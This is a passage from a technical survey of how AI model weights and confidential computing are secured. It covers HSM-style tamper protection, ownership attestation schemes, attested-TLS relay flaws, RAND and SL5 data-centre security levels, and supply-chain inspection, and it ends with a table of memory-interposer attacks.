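The record of unbroken devices is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because few researchers have the time and equipment to attack a level 4 device, and the makers disclose little about their designs. A government that had broken one would keep quiet about it. Petrie and Aarne themselves think nation-state attackers can likely defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Still, an attacker who must spend months and ruin several samples for each accelerator is in a much worse position than one with a $1,000 interposer.

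Researchers also disagree about whether accelerators need to respond to tampering or only reveal it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for tamper evidence, modelled on the inspection of nuclear material. A state would expect to be caught if it broke the seals on many accelerators, which may be enough to deter it. Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for checking past use, but want accelerators to disable themselves where a treaty restricts future use.

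A broken seal is little help to a model's owner once someone has copied the weights, because nobody can recall them. Protection against theft therefore needs more than evidence of tampering. It needs something closer to what an HSM does, which protection against cheating on an agreement may not need.

### An HSM guards a few keys

The main objection is that HSMs succeed because their task is small. According to *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor* (Weingart, 1999), the 4758 had a 486-class processor and 4 megabytes of working memory, and it performed about 20 operations a second with RSA, a common method of signing and encrypting. An accelerator in NVIDIA's DGX B300 has 72,000 times as much memory. Much of this gap comes from a quarter-century of progress in chips, but the 4770 still runs on a few small PowerPC cores.

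The difference in size affects almost every part of the defence. An HSM can erase its secrets in under a millisecond because it only has to erase one small key. The 4770 leaves most of its customers' keys on the host in encrypted form and decrypts them inside the card. An accelerator could use the same method if its memory were encrypted, but its HBM holds the weights in the clear, so erasing a key would not remove them. The chip would have to overwrite hundreds of gigabytes or lose power and wait for the data to decay, which takes longer when the memory is cold.

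Heat is another difficulty. An HSM can sit in solid resin because it produces little heat. Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200, all of which has to escape through whatever surrounds the chip. Sensors would also be harder to calibrate. The 4770 treats a temperature above 83 °C as abnormal, and a busy accelerator can come close to that in ordinary work. The accelerator's power use also jumps within milliseconds as its workload changes, so a sensor tuned to catch voltage glitches would have to tolerate large, harmless swings.

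Nobody repairs a level 4 card. The 4770, for example, has no maintenance role, and its owner replaces it after a hard tamper event. Banks can accept this because they keep spare cards and encrypted copies of their keys. Replacement would suit large AI data centres less well because their hardware fails so often. A false alarm that permanently destroyed an accelerator would be expensive, and one that destroyed a whole sealed server would be even more so.

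An HSM in the same rack would not solve the problem on its own. It could guard the key that decrypts a model and release it only to an approved accelerator, but it could not protect the weights once the accelerator had decrypted them. BitLocker has the same weakness when it uses a separate TPM.

These objections are persuasive against putting an accelerator in an unmodified HSM case, but much less so against protecting its identity keys to the same standard. A signing key takes up a few dozen bytes and needs hardly any power to use, and forged attestation is the attack with the widest consequences. Intel's attestation keys were vulnerable to interposers because the enclave that uses them runs in ordinary server memory. A key that never left a small shielded block would not have crossed the wires to that memory. Shielding the key would protect relying parties from impostors, though it would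 not stop someone from tapping the genuine machine. Petrie and Aarne want to protect the data as well, which requires removing 1,200 watts of heat through a tamper-detecting enclosure.

### Attacks through the front door

Even a perfect enclosure would not prevent attacks that use the commands the device accepts from outside. The University of Cambridge's page concludes that the 4758 has no known physical attack, but the page is the first part of an account of how Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted a key from one without touching the mesh. They used legitimate commands to make the card encrypt data under many short keys. Finding any one of thousands of keys is far quicker than finding a particular key, and the short key they found let them obtain stronger ones. They needed ten minutes' access to the card and a $995 circuit board. IBM later changed the software.

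Another attack exploited the way banks check a customer's PIN. The HSM derives the correct PIN from the account number by encrypting it and using a table to convert the result into decimal digits. It reports only whether the customer's PIN matches. Some HSMs accepted the table from whoever sent the command. Bond and Piotr Zieliński showed in 2003 that a dishonest programmer could alter the table slightly and use the yes-or-no answers to work out which digits the PIN contained. Finding a PIN took about 15 guesses on average, compared with thousands for ordinary guessing. The attack used only permitted commands, so it did not trigger the tamper protection in the HSM's case.

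Plain programming errors can be worse. In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger found flaws in a commercial HSM's handling of commands that let them take all its secrets and install firmware that survived an update. Processor keys are exposed to this kind of failure too. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 the researcher Ermolov extracted a root key for Intel's SGX from the fuses of an older chip by running unauthorised microcode, the low-level code that controls a processor. Intel can't change the fuses in chips it has already sold.

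An accelerator has a much larger command interface than an HSM. The long-used second version of PKCS#11, the standard command set that the 4770's interface resembles, has about 70 functions, whereas NVIDIA's driver has 1,588 command types. Tenants also run their own programs on the accelerator. The number of commands is only a rough measure of risk, because a single badly designed one can be enough to compromise a device. Still, the difference suggests that a maker who copied the HSM's physical enclosure would also have to keep the interface small, as HSM makers do. That would be hard to do, because customers buy accelerators to run almost anything.

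## The case for proving where a machine is and who controls it

A customer who relies on a guarded building to protect a machine needs to know that the machine is inside it, but a server in a garage passes the same attestation checks as one in a locked cage. Several groups therefore want to add a second signature to attestation, from whoever owns the machine or the building. The signature would let the customer choose whom to trust with the hardware and refuse everyone else, but it would not stop a physical attack.

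### Why open networks needed this first

Flashbots, which builds trading systems for the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Mind the Gap* that ordinary cloud customers had little need for proof of location because they have a contract with a provider such as Google and can sue if something goes wrong. Some blockchain networks, however, admitted any machine with a valid attestation, and the people running those machines could be anonymous or could be competing with the network's users. In one Flashbots service, traders upload secret trading code to a confidential virtual machine that Flashbots operates, so they need to know that Flashbots does not physically control the server.

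The interposer attacks of autumn 2025 hit these networks hardest. As the TEE.fail researchers point out, many blockchain projects used TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test version of one network, Secret, which then sent them the secret seed its trusted machines share. The team advised networks to stop admitting arbitrary machines, and the post reports that every network that published a response either already had other admission controls or added them.

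Users of AI services are in a similar position. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that runs a model on confidential virtual machines at a well-known cloud provider. The company knows where its machines are, but the people sending it prompts cannot check this.

Four schemes supply the missing statement in different ways.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors covered | State in 2026 |
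|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Whoever keeps the list | Any with a readable identity number | In use on some blockchain networks |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or someone acting for it | Intel, for SGX and TDX | Draft format and open-source tools |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues its own certificates | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | Intel, for TDX | Prototype on Google Cloud |

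### Allow-lists of named processors

Each server processor with a TEE has a unique identity number, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate for its signing key. A relying party can keep an allow-list of the numbers it will accept. It checks the manufacturer's signature as usual and then checks that the number is on the list. This works even against someone who has extracted a signing key from a machine in a garage, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's number, which is not on the list.

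Deciding what goes on the list is the difficult part. Secret now lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join automatically because Microsoft signs a certificate for them, while other machines need a vote or an entry on a list. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, a position paper from June 2025, had suggested having an independent body certify the location and using sensors to detect intruders.

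The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain companies, does something close to this. Its members check in person that a particular processor is where its operator says, then add it to a shared registry by majority vote. The Ritual post describes two stricter levels of checking that the alliance had planned but not deployed, and expresses doubt that visits to individual processors can scale to large fleets. A visit also shows only where the machine was that day, so a dishonest operator could later move the server, or leave it in place and fit an interposer. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists tamper-evident radio tags among the alliance's registration measures, and these could reveal a move if someone keeps checking them.

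### Certificates from the owner

Intel has turned its October 2025 suggestion, that owners identify their machines by certificate, into a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, submitted it in July as a draft to the IETF, which sets internet standards. It works as follows:

1. The cloud company records the permanent number of every processor it buys.
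2. When a server first starts, it generates a second number for the whole platform. A manifest signed by Intel ties this number to the processors inside.
3. The company signs a statement that the platform with this number belongs to a named owner, preferably identified by an internet domain name.
4. The relying party checks the server's attestation, which contains the platform number, and looks for a signed statement with the same number.

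The signer and the owner can be different organisations, so the relying party has to decide whether it trusts both. Intel's checking software reports the owner's name and leaves that decision to the relying party.

The platform number survives firmware updates, but a factory reset replaces it, which cancels every statement about the old number. A careful owner resets a server before selling it. Flashbots points out that a stolen server keeps its number, and that a dishonest data centre could pass endorsed servers to an accomplice without resetting them. The draft provides no way to revoke a single statement. The signer can revoke its own certificate, but that cancels every statement signed under it. Intel's tool makes each statement valid for five years by default, which is far too long for a claim about who has a machine today. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. If a company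 reissued its statements weekly, a thief could use a stolen server's statement for only a few days.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea using ordinary internet certificates, and it extends to AMD and Arm. An organisation reads each processor's identity number from evidence signed by the manufacturer, then signs a certificate containing that number. The relying party compares the number with the one in the machine's attestation. Sakurai chose to certify the identity number because the chip's attestation keys change with every security update, so certificates for those keys would need constant reissuing. The organisation can also publish a list of revoked certificates, which lets it disown a single stolen server faster than with POE.

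The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on both Intel TEEs in Sakurai's tests. Sakurai used an emulator for Arm because no production hardware was available. The check adds little delay, but nobody has shown that relying parties can judge the organisations behind the certificates. TEE Anchor lets any organisation vouch for its machines, even one that keeps its servers in an unlocked office. Sakurai leaves physical security and honest purchasing to the organisation and excludes attackers who can reach its machines.

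AMD can give a registered cloud company's servers a signing key derived for that company, so the signature shows which cloud the server belongs to. This does much the same job as POE, but only for cloud companies. The Ritual post says that nobody had announced an equivalent of POE for AMD, which is true only of a scheme open to any owner.

### Tying a virtual machine to a cloud

An ownership certificate does not show what software the owner runs underneath the customer's virtual machine. A compromised administrator could run a modified hypervisor on a properly endorsed server and use it for side-channel attacks. Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which also checks this software. It combines the processor's attestation, which Intel vouches for, with a signed startup record from a TPM that the cloud company has certified.

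Asking for both statements is not enough, because they could be genuine but come from different machines. An attacker could run the virtual machine in a garage and forward the TPM requests to a server rented in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" attack, and DCEA links the two statements in four steps to prevent it.

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT records fingerprints of the hypervisor and other host software in the physical TPM.
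2. A virtual TPM, which is a software version that serves the customer's virtual machine, creates a signing key. The key works only while the startup record matches an approved one, and the physical TPM signs a fingerprint of it.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts the same key's fingerprint into its own attestation, which is then signed under Intel's chain of keys.
4. The relying party sends a fresh random number and receives both statements. It checks that both contain the number, that the signatures lead back to Intel and to the cloud company, that the key fingerprints match and that the two startup records agree.

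If the attacker forwards an answer from another server's TPM, the answer will have the wrong key fingerprint. The right key works only when the host is running approved software, and that software has to refuse requests from other machines.

This full version requires the customer to rent a whole server. In a simpler version for ordinary rented virtual machines, the cloud company runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, so the customer relies much more on the company's honesty. In both versions, the company could attack its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues assume it won't, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain.

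Rezabek and colleagues also prove mathematically that DCEA is as good as an ideal TEE that can prove its location in the cloud, assuming that nobody can forge the processor's signature. The attacks of autumn 2025 made such forgery possible. Someone who extracted an Intel key from a machine in a garage could write any fingerprint into a forged attestation and pair it with a genuine answer from a rented cloud server. The forged attestation would still contain the garage machine's identity number, but the published steps do not include checking that number against a list of the cloud's processors. POE would add that check. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using the two schemes together as an additional layer of defence, but the combination looks necessary against extracted keys.

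On Google Cloud, a signed record from the virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, the processor's attestation 0.05 seconds and the comparison 0.2 seconds, or roughly 0.6 seconds in total. The full version would take nearly two seconds if the steps ran one after another, because the physical TPM is slower and attestation took 1.1 seconds on Rezabek and colleagues' own server. Either delay is acceptable at the start of a session. Availability is a bigger obstacle, since only Google, of the five clouds they compared, offered everything that both versions need. AMD's processors also lack the runtime records that DCEA compares.

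Sakurai objects that TPMs are slow and have weaknesses of their own, such as one exploited in a 2020 attack that recovered TPM signing keys by timing the chip. This is a fair reason to prefer plain certificates when the relying party only needs to know who owns the machine, but a weaker one when the relying party also distrusts the hypervisor, which TEE Anchor does not check.

### How much a name proves

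None of these schemes measures where a machine is. Methods that do, such as timing network signals or using satellite positioning, are too imprecise or need extra hardware, according to Rezabek and colleagues. The relying party instead infers the location from a statement by an owner or a witness. In colocation, an ownership certificate would name the cloud company that owns the server but not the landlord.

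The Ritual post notes that adding operators helps correctness but hurts secrecy. If ten operators run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong answer, but if all ten hold the same secret, any one of them can leak it. A company deciding where to send its model weights should therefore keep its list of accepted owners as short as it can.

### When the client checks one machine and talks to another

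A relying party also has to know that the machine it checked is the one at the other end of its connection. Secure web connections use the TLS protocol, in which a server proves its name with a certificate. *Attested TLS* adds attestation, so the client can tell that its encrypted connection ends inside a TEE. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several groups of co-authors showed that common versions of attested TLS can fail in two ways.

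In a *diversion attack*, the client's connection goes to the wrong server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two designs, one from Intel and one proposed to the IETF, that send attestation in place of the server's usual certificate. The client then learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. According to the IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an attacker on the network who has the attestation key of any one machine in the world can redirect a connection meant for a particular provider. Ownership certificates are a good defence, because the attacker's machine would not have one from that provider. Keeping the server's usual certificate alongside the attestation also helps.

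In a *relay attack*, the client receives a valid attestation from an uncompromised machine, but the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection during setup. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, they found that none of the seven prevented relaying.

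The seven failures differ in severity. In the simplest method, the attestation contains only a random number that the client chose. An attacker can pass the number to a sound machine and send its answer back, without stealing anything. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list Meta's private AI processing as using this method. Other methods put the server's temporary public key into the attestation, so the attacker must first obtain the matching private key. The public record of the flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, includes this condition (Securitricks, *CVE-2026-33697*, 2026). An attacker might get the key through a software bug or an interposer. In a set of slides, Sardar (2026) adds a third route, in which someone outside the virtual machine supplied the key and kept a copy.

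Developers have taken the findings seriously. By September 2026 there were eleven published vulnerability entries, although at least three of them record the same flaw in Cocos AI. One proposed standard was withdrawn in July. Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the hardware is sound and that the fault lies in how these designs tie attestation to a connection. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, but the point is correct, because the attacks use genuine attestations.

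The remedy is to tie the attestation to something that only the two ends of the current connection share. Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI has changed its design in this direction. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes attesting the server's contribution to the current connection's key, while still checking the server's name separately. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues doubt that attestation during connection setup can ever be enough. They write that attestation after setup may prevent relaying and would make the earlier step unnecessary.

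Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also protects against relaying, because an attacker would need a physical attack to steal a private key from the uncompromised machine, and the certificate shows that the machine is somewhere physical attacks can't happen. The argument works only if the customer's own software never leaks the key, which Sakurai assumes. It also addresses only the likelihood of theft. Once an attacker has the key, TEE Anchor can't detect a relay, because the relayed attestation comes from a properly endorsed machine whose identity number matches the certificate. DCEA's proof has a similar limit, since it shows that the virtual machine and the TPM are on the same server but not that the client's connection ends there. A relying party therefore needs an attestation tied to its connection as well as proof of who owns the machine.

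### Whether any scheme covers the accelerator

All four schemes identify the host's processor but not the accelerators attached to it. This matters because an attacker can pass off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, as TEE.fail demonstrated. For now, a relying party that accepts an endorsed host has to trust its software to check the accelerators.

An owner could sign certificates for accelerators too, since each has its own identity key. Sakurai says that TEE Anchor would work for any TEE whose identity number can be read securely, but tested it only on processors. Separate certificates would bring back the mix-and-match problem, because a host and an accelerator with the same owner could still be in different servers. So the owner would have to certify which eight accelerators belong with which host, and issue a new certificate whenever a technician replaced one.

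## The case for secured buildings and inspected supply chains

A customer can use an ownership certificate to check who owns the machine that answered, but not whether someone altered the machine on its way to the owner or bribed a technician after it arrived. People who expect a foreign intelligence service to try both methods want AI companies to build data centres much like the facilities where governments handle secret intelligence, and to inspect hardware from the factory to the rack. Most of them also want better protection in the chip, because a state can try many kinds of attack at once.

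### How RAND ranks attackers and defences

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US research organisation RAND. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government about how attackers might steal a model's weights. The report sorts attacks into five "operational capacities" according to the resources and skill behind them, and defines a matching security level (SL) for each. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

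| Level | Attacker it should stop | Physical measures | Hardware supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre | No specific measure |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, authorised entry, visitor logs | Review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Constant guarding or locking, sweeps for unauthorised devices | Security considered when buying hardware |
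| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | More guards, no personal devices nearby, basic protection against eavesdropping on emissions | Audits of the source code in hardware |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, routine inspection of equipment | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. One category, unauthorised physical access, contains seven methods that range from planting a portable device to a military takeover. RAND puts other physical attacks in different categories. It lists eavesdropping on emissions under unusual access to data, tampering with accelerators under attacks specific to AI, and bribing a technician under human intelligence. This spread supports RAND's main argument that strong protection in one category does not make up for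 a gap in another, since a locked hall does little to protect a server that arrived with an interposer inside.

The experts scored each attack method by how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the corresponding attack looked feasible. Eight of the 38 methods looked feasible only for attackers with one of the two state-level capacities, so a company can defend itself well against criminals and still lack protection against these eight methods.

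The scores are rough averages of the views of experts, who largely agreed about software attacks but differed widely about physical access, supply chains and side channels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND leans towards caution because most state operations never become public, so the known cases understate the danger. That secrecy is a good reason to plan for more than the public record shows, but it also makes the scores hard to check.

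RAND recommends that companies secure both the building and the chip. It makes confidential computing a requirement for SL4, and for SL5 it recommends developing devices similar to HSMs with an interface designed for machine learning. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach.

### What the SL5 Standard asks for

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, has begun to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding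 to do so.

The building rules draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US agencies and their contractors handle secret intelligence. Any system with network access to a protected model must be in a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. It can have windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through interlocking doors, and motion sensors cover the interior. If protected material is outside an approved safe, as the weights in a running server presumably are, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

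The draft also requires protection against side channels. Red Zones need radio shielding and their own power conditioning, so that nobody can learn from the supply line what the machines are doing. Racks that process protected models need further shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. This would stop an eavesdropper in the next cage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified sites.

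Under the personnel rules, only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs a continuous escort, and their activities must be logged. The company vets its own staff with a questionnaire modelled on the one for US government clearances, but it can consult only sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this vetting may not be enough against a state and that companies may need the government's help.

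Inside the building, the weights stay in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connection. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. At one megabit a second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about six months to copy out. The limit works even if an intruder controls all the software, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, which the building's rules have to prevent.

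Companies would also have to change their purchase contracts to require accelerators with a root of trust, encrypted links between chips, attestation, and memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell still relies on the host's TEE for that isolation.

The draft's most demanding requirement is tamper protection wherever confidential data exist in plaintext. In a current accelerator, that includes the processor and its HBM as well as the root of trust, so shielding only the block that holds the signing keys would not be enough. The draft does not specify a mechanism, although it mentions erasing data when the chip detects an attack. Buyers would have to raise these requirements before the chip's design is final. One open question listed in the draft is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

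The plan for buildings looks weak on certification. The US government accredits rooms for secret intelligence, but under the draft a company's own security chief would certify its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It would give an outside customer less independent assurance than an ordinary SOC 2 report, which comes from another firm.

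The draft also cites versions of the government rules from 2010 to 2020. *Leasing SCIF Space*, by the lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), describes the US government's 2025 changes to those rules as the largest in 15 years, with significant changes on radio-frequency and electromagnetic threats. The draft is therefore out of date on a subject central to side channels. The task force does not regard the old rules as sufficient, and one of its members was scheduled to present "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres, at a July workshop at NIST (2026).

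### A data centre that does only one job

RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes a more radical approach, proposing purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models and do not train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which physically carry data in only one direction. An inference service needs one path for incoming prompts and another for outgoing answers, but each can be narrow and separately checked. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components meet their specifications. The software would be fixed, and few people could enter the facility.

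Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps a data centre has to perform, removed every step and feature they could do without, and set constraints on the rest. Their design has no networking, takes in few physical supplies, needs almost nobody on site, and may deliver its answers late or intermittently. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". This is persuasive for physical attacks, because each delivery or repair visit the design removes gives an attacker one less chance to fit an interposer.

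RAND now considers these facilities buildable with proven technology. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because its 2024 report judged that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state, and the new design uses neither off-the-shelf products nor an ordinary internet connection. It is still a proposal, and RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping.

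The design also does not suit most customers. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the design's restrictions limit general use. Frequent hardware failures are another difficulty. An operator could install spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place, but would then pay for expensive chips that sit idle.

### What NIST's draft leaves for later

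A public standard for commercial data centres could be less extreme than either SL5 design. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST published an initial draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026. In it, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They divide the computing environment into four zones (access, management, computing and data storage) and then describe the threats that AI adds.

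People who plan for attacks by a state want to add measures ranging from the perimeter to the supply chain, but the draft leaves nearly all of these to a related initiative. NIST has started to gather material on these subjects, and its July workshop had a session on construction and physical security. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper by the think tank IAPS, calls for the government to go further. It suggests that NIST write its standard with the National Security Agency, the Department of Defense and other bodies. It also proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, appoint programme managers for AI hardware security and for the physical supply chain. The second proposal addresses risks that a building standard cannot cover, because much of the supply chain lies outside any data centre.

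### Keeping track of a server from factory to rack

The supply-chain part of this position depends on custody, which means knowing who has had a machine and being able to tell if they changed it. Apple has given the fullest public account of how a company can do this. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices on servers that Apple designed around its own chips. Apple described the process in June 2024:

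1. At the factory, staff make an inventory of each server's components and take high-resolution images of them.
2. They seal the server and activate a tamper switch, which registers if someone opens the case.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, staff check it again before it can join the service. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources.
4. An outside observer who is not affiliated with Apple monitors the process.
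5. Apple issues a certificate for the server's own hardware keys, and a customer's device refuses to send data to a server without one.

The images give inspectors a known good example to compare with, which ordinary audits lack. Someone adding an interposer during shipping would have to open the case and leave an extra part inside. Cross-checking makes it harder for one dishonest employee to approve an altered server.

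The last step also matters to the relying party because it certifies that the machine passed an inspection, which an ownership certificate does not. The customer's device can check this certification automatically, but the customer still has to trust Apple's account of what the inspection involved. Apple did not name the observer in that account.

A photograph of a circuit board does not show what is inside a chip, so inspectors could miss altered silicon or a chip swapped for one that looks identical. Thiergart and colleagues ask for stronger methods, including X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, both before first use and periodically afterwards. Repeat inspections matter because servers are repaired throughout their working lives. A tamper switch can't distinguish a legitimate repair from a malicious one, so an operator would have to re-inspect a server each time a technician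 opened it.

The number of machines the operator inspects also matters. If an attacker has altered one server in a delivery of 1,000, inspectors who examine 50 at random have a 5% chance of finding it. If the attacker has altered 100, the chance of finding at least one is above 99%. Sampling therefore detects widespread tampering well but protects model weights poorly, since one altered server may be enough to steal them. Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that features such as memory isolation work. A sample is reasonable for finding a design flaw, which every chip of that model would share, but a search for implants has to cover every machine that will hold the weights.

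In case its inspections miss an altered server, Apple also routes requests so that an attacker who controls one server can't steer a chosen person's data to it. An outside relay hides the sender's IP address, and the system picks servers without knowing who sent the request. This routing doesn't protect a model's weights in the same way, because any server that runs the whole model holds all of them.

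Most companies can't copy this process easily. Apple designs the chip, the server and the software, and its chips have their memory inside the package, so there are no memory sockets where an interposer could be inserted. A company that buys accelerators from NVIDIA and servers from another manufacturer would need both companies to supply reference images and keep records of who handled each part. The SL5 draft tries to achieve this through contracts, with security terms that suppliers must pass on to their own suppliers.

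### Outside review of firmware and roots of trust

A shipper or technician could also replace a device's firmware, which a camera can't detect. Attestation can detect this if the relying party knows which firmware to expect, but that information normally comes from the manufacturer. Independent review gives the buyer a second opinion. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, started a review programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes its use of approved outside reviewers, continuing assessments and published reports. A report can include the fingerprint of the firmware that was reviewed, so a buyer can compare it with the fingerprint in a device's attestation. S.A.F.E. did not specify what a secure device should contain, but a companion called S.O.L.I.D.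 added requirements for particular kinds of device in January 2026.

Caliptra applies a similar idea to the root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 as a shared design that chipmakers can build into their processors. The circuit design and firmware are public, so outside researchers can search them for flaws and hidden functions. But researchers can't tell from the published design whether a factory followed it, and the manufacturer still controls how the chip gets its secret keys.

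Firmware review programmes are a good defence against malicious or careless firmware but offer little against an interposer, which can read memory without changing the firmware the reviewers approved. Firmware review and physical inspection are therefore both necessary.

### Cost, delay and shared buildings

Construction is expensive even for companies used to government work. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group, describes "a significant price tag" for meeting the revised ICD 705 and reports that most companies spent most of 2025 deciding which secure areas were critical. Those areas are mainly workspaces for people. A data hall has far more power and cooling lines, and each one that passes through the wall must do so without weakening the barrier. The SL5 draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, which could change the cost considerably.

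Lost productivity may cost more than construction. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research, and some thought that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights. The SL5 draft bans interactive programming inside the enclaves and may make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft assumes that leading companies will earn more from using their models for internal research than from selling access to them. A company that depends on income from its public service could not move that service onto a network with no outside connection.

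Supporters respond that companies can prepare now and decide later. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to give US companies and the government that option. The task force's host expects, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that without such an effort AI will automate much of its own development before anyone reaches SL5. Starting early makes sense for chips and buildings because money can't shorten their lead times by much, but it also means paying for them before anyone knows whether they will be necessary.

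Shared buildings are the hardest to secure. The wire cage in an ordinary colocation hall is not a continuous barrier, and it blocks neither sound nor radio signals. Its tenant also shares power, cooling and fire protection with neighbours. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how to isolate such shared systems between Red Zones, and the Foundation for American Innovation confines its analysis to data centres with one owner and one tenant. Secure space can be rented, since contractors already lease rooms for secret intelligence from commercial landlords. A large AI company could lease a whole hall, have it rebuilt, and escort the landlord's technicians whenever they entered. A company renting a few racks could not expect a landlord to agree to this.

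A customer who rents cloud servers benefits only indirectly. The SL5 designs protect a model's owner from outsiders and disloyal staff, and assume that the owner controls the building or at least its own part of it. They do not help a customer who distrusts the cloud company itself. RAND also warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

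## How hard it is to tap or alter a server's memory

How much to spend on guards, tamper-responding cases or supply-chain inspections depends partly on how hard a physical attack is. An ordinary locked hall may be enough for most customers if tapping a server's memory takes a laboratory and a team of specialists, since few attackers other than states will try it. The hall protects them much less if a bribed technician can do it with a cheap board during a repair. Six attacks published since 2020 provide direct evidence of the difficulty. All of them target the host's memory modules, not the accelerator's own memory.

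| Attack | Equipment | Target | Reads or alters | Software control also needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | About $170,000 | Early SGX | Reads addresses | Operating system | Inferred much of a program's private data |
| BadRAM (December 2024) | About $10 | SEV-SNP | Alters | Hypervisor | Faked attestation and put backdoors in virtual machines |
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | About $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Alters, and on Intel also reads | Operating system or hypervisor | Read and wrote enclave memory; got past AMD's fix for BadRAM |
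| WireTap (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 memory | Reads | Probably the operating system | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Reads | Operating system kernel | Extracted an Intel attestation key, and signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 in parts | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Alters | Hypervisor and startup firmware | Forged attestation on TDX; made virtual machines use old data |

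DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and a device built for one does not work with the other. Servers for current accelerators use DDR5, so TEE.fail and DDRop are the most relevant to them.

### The $170,000 attack

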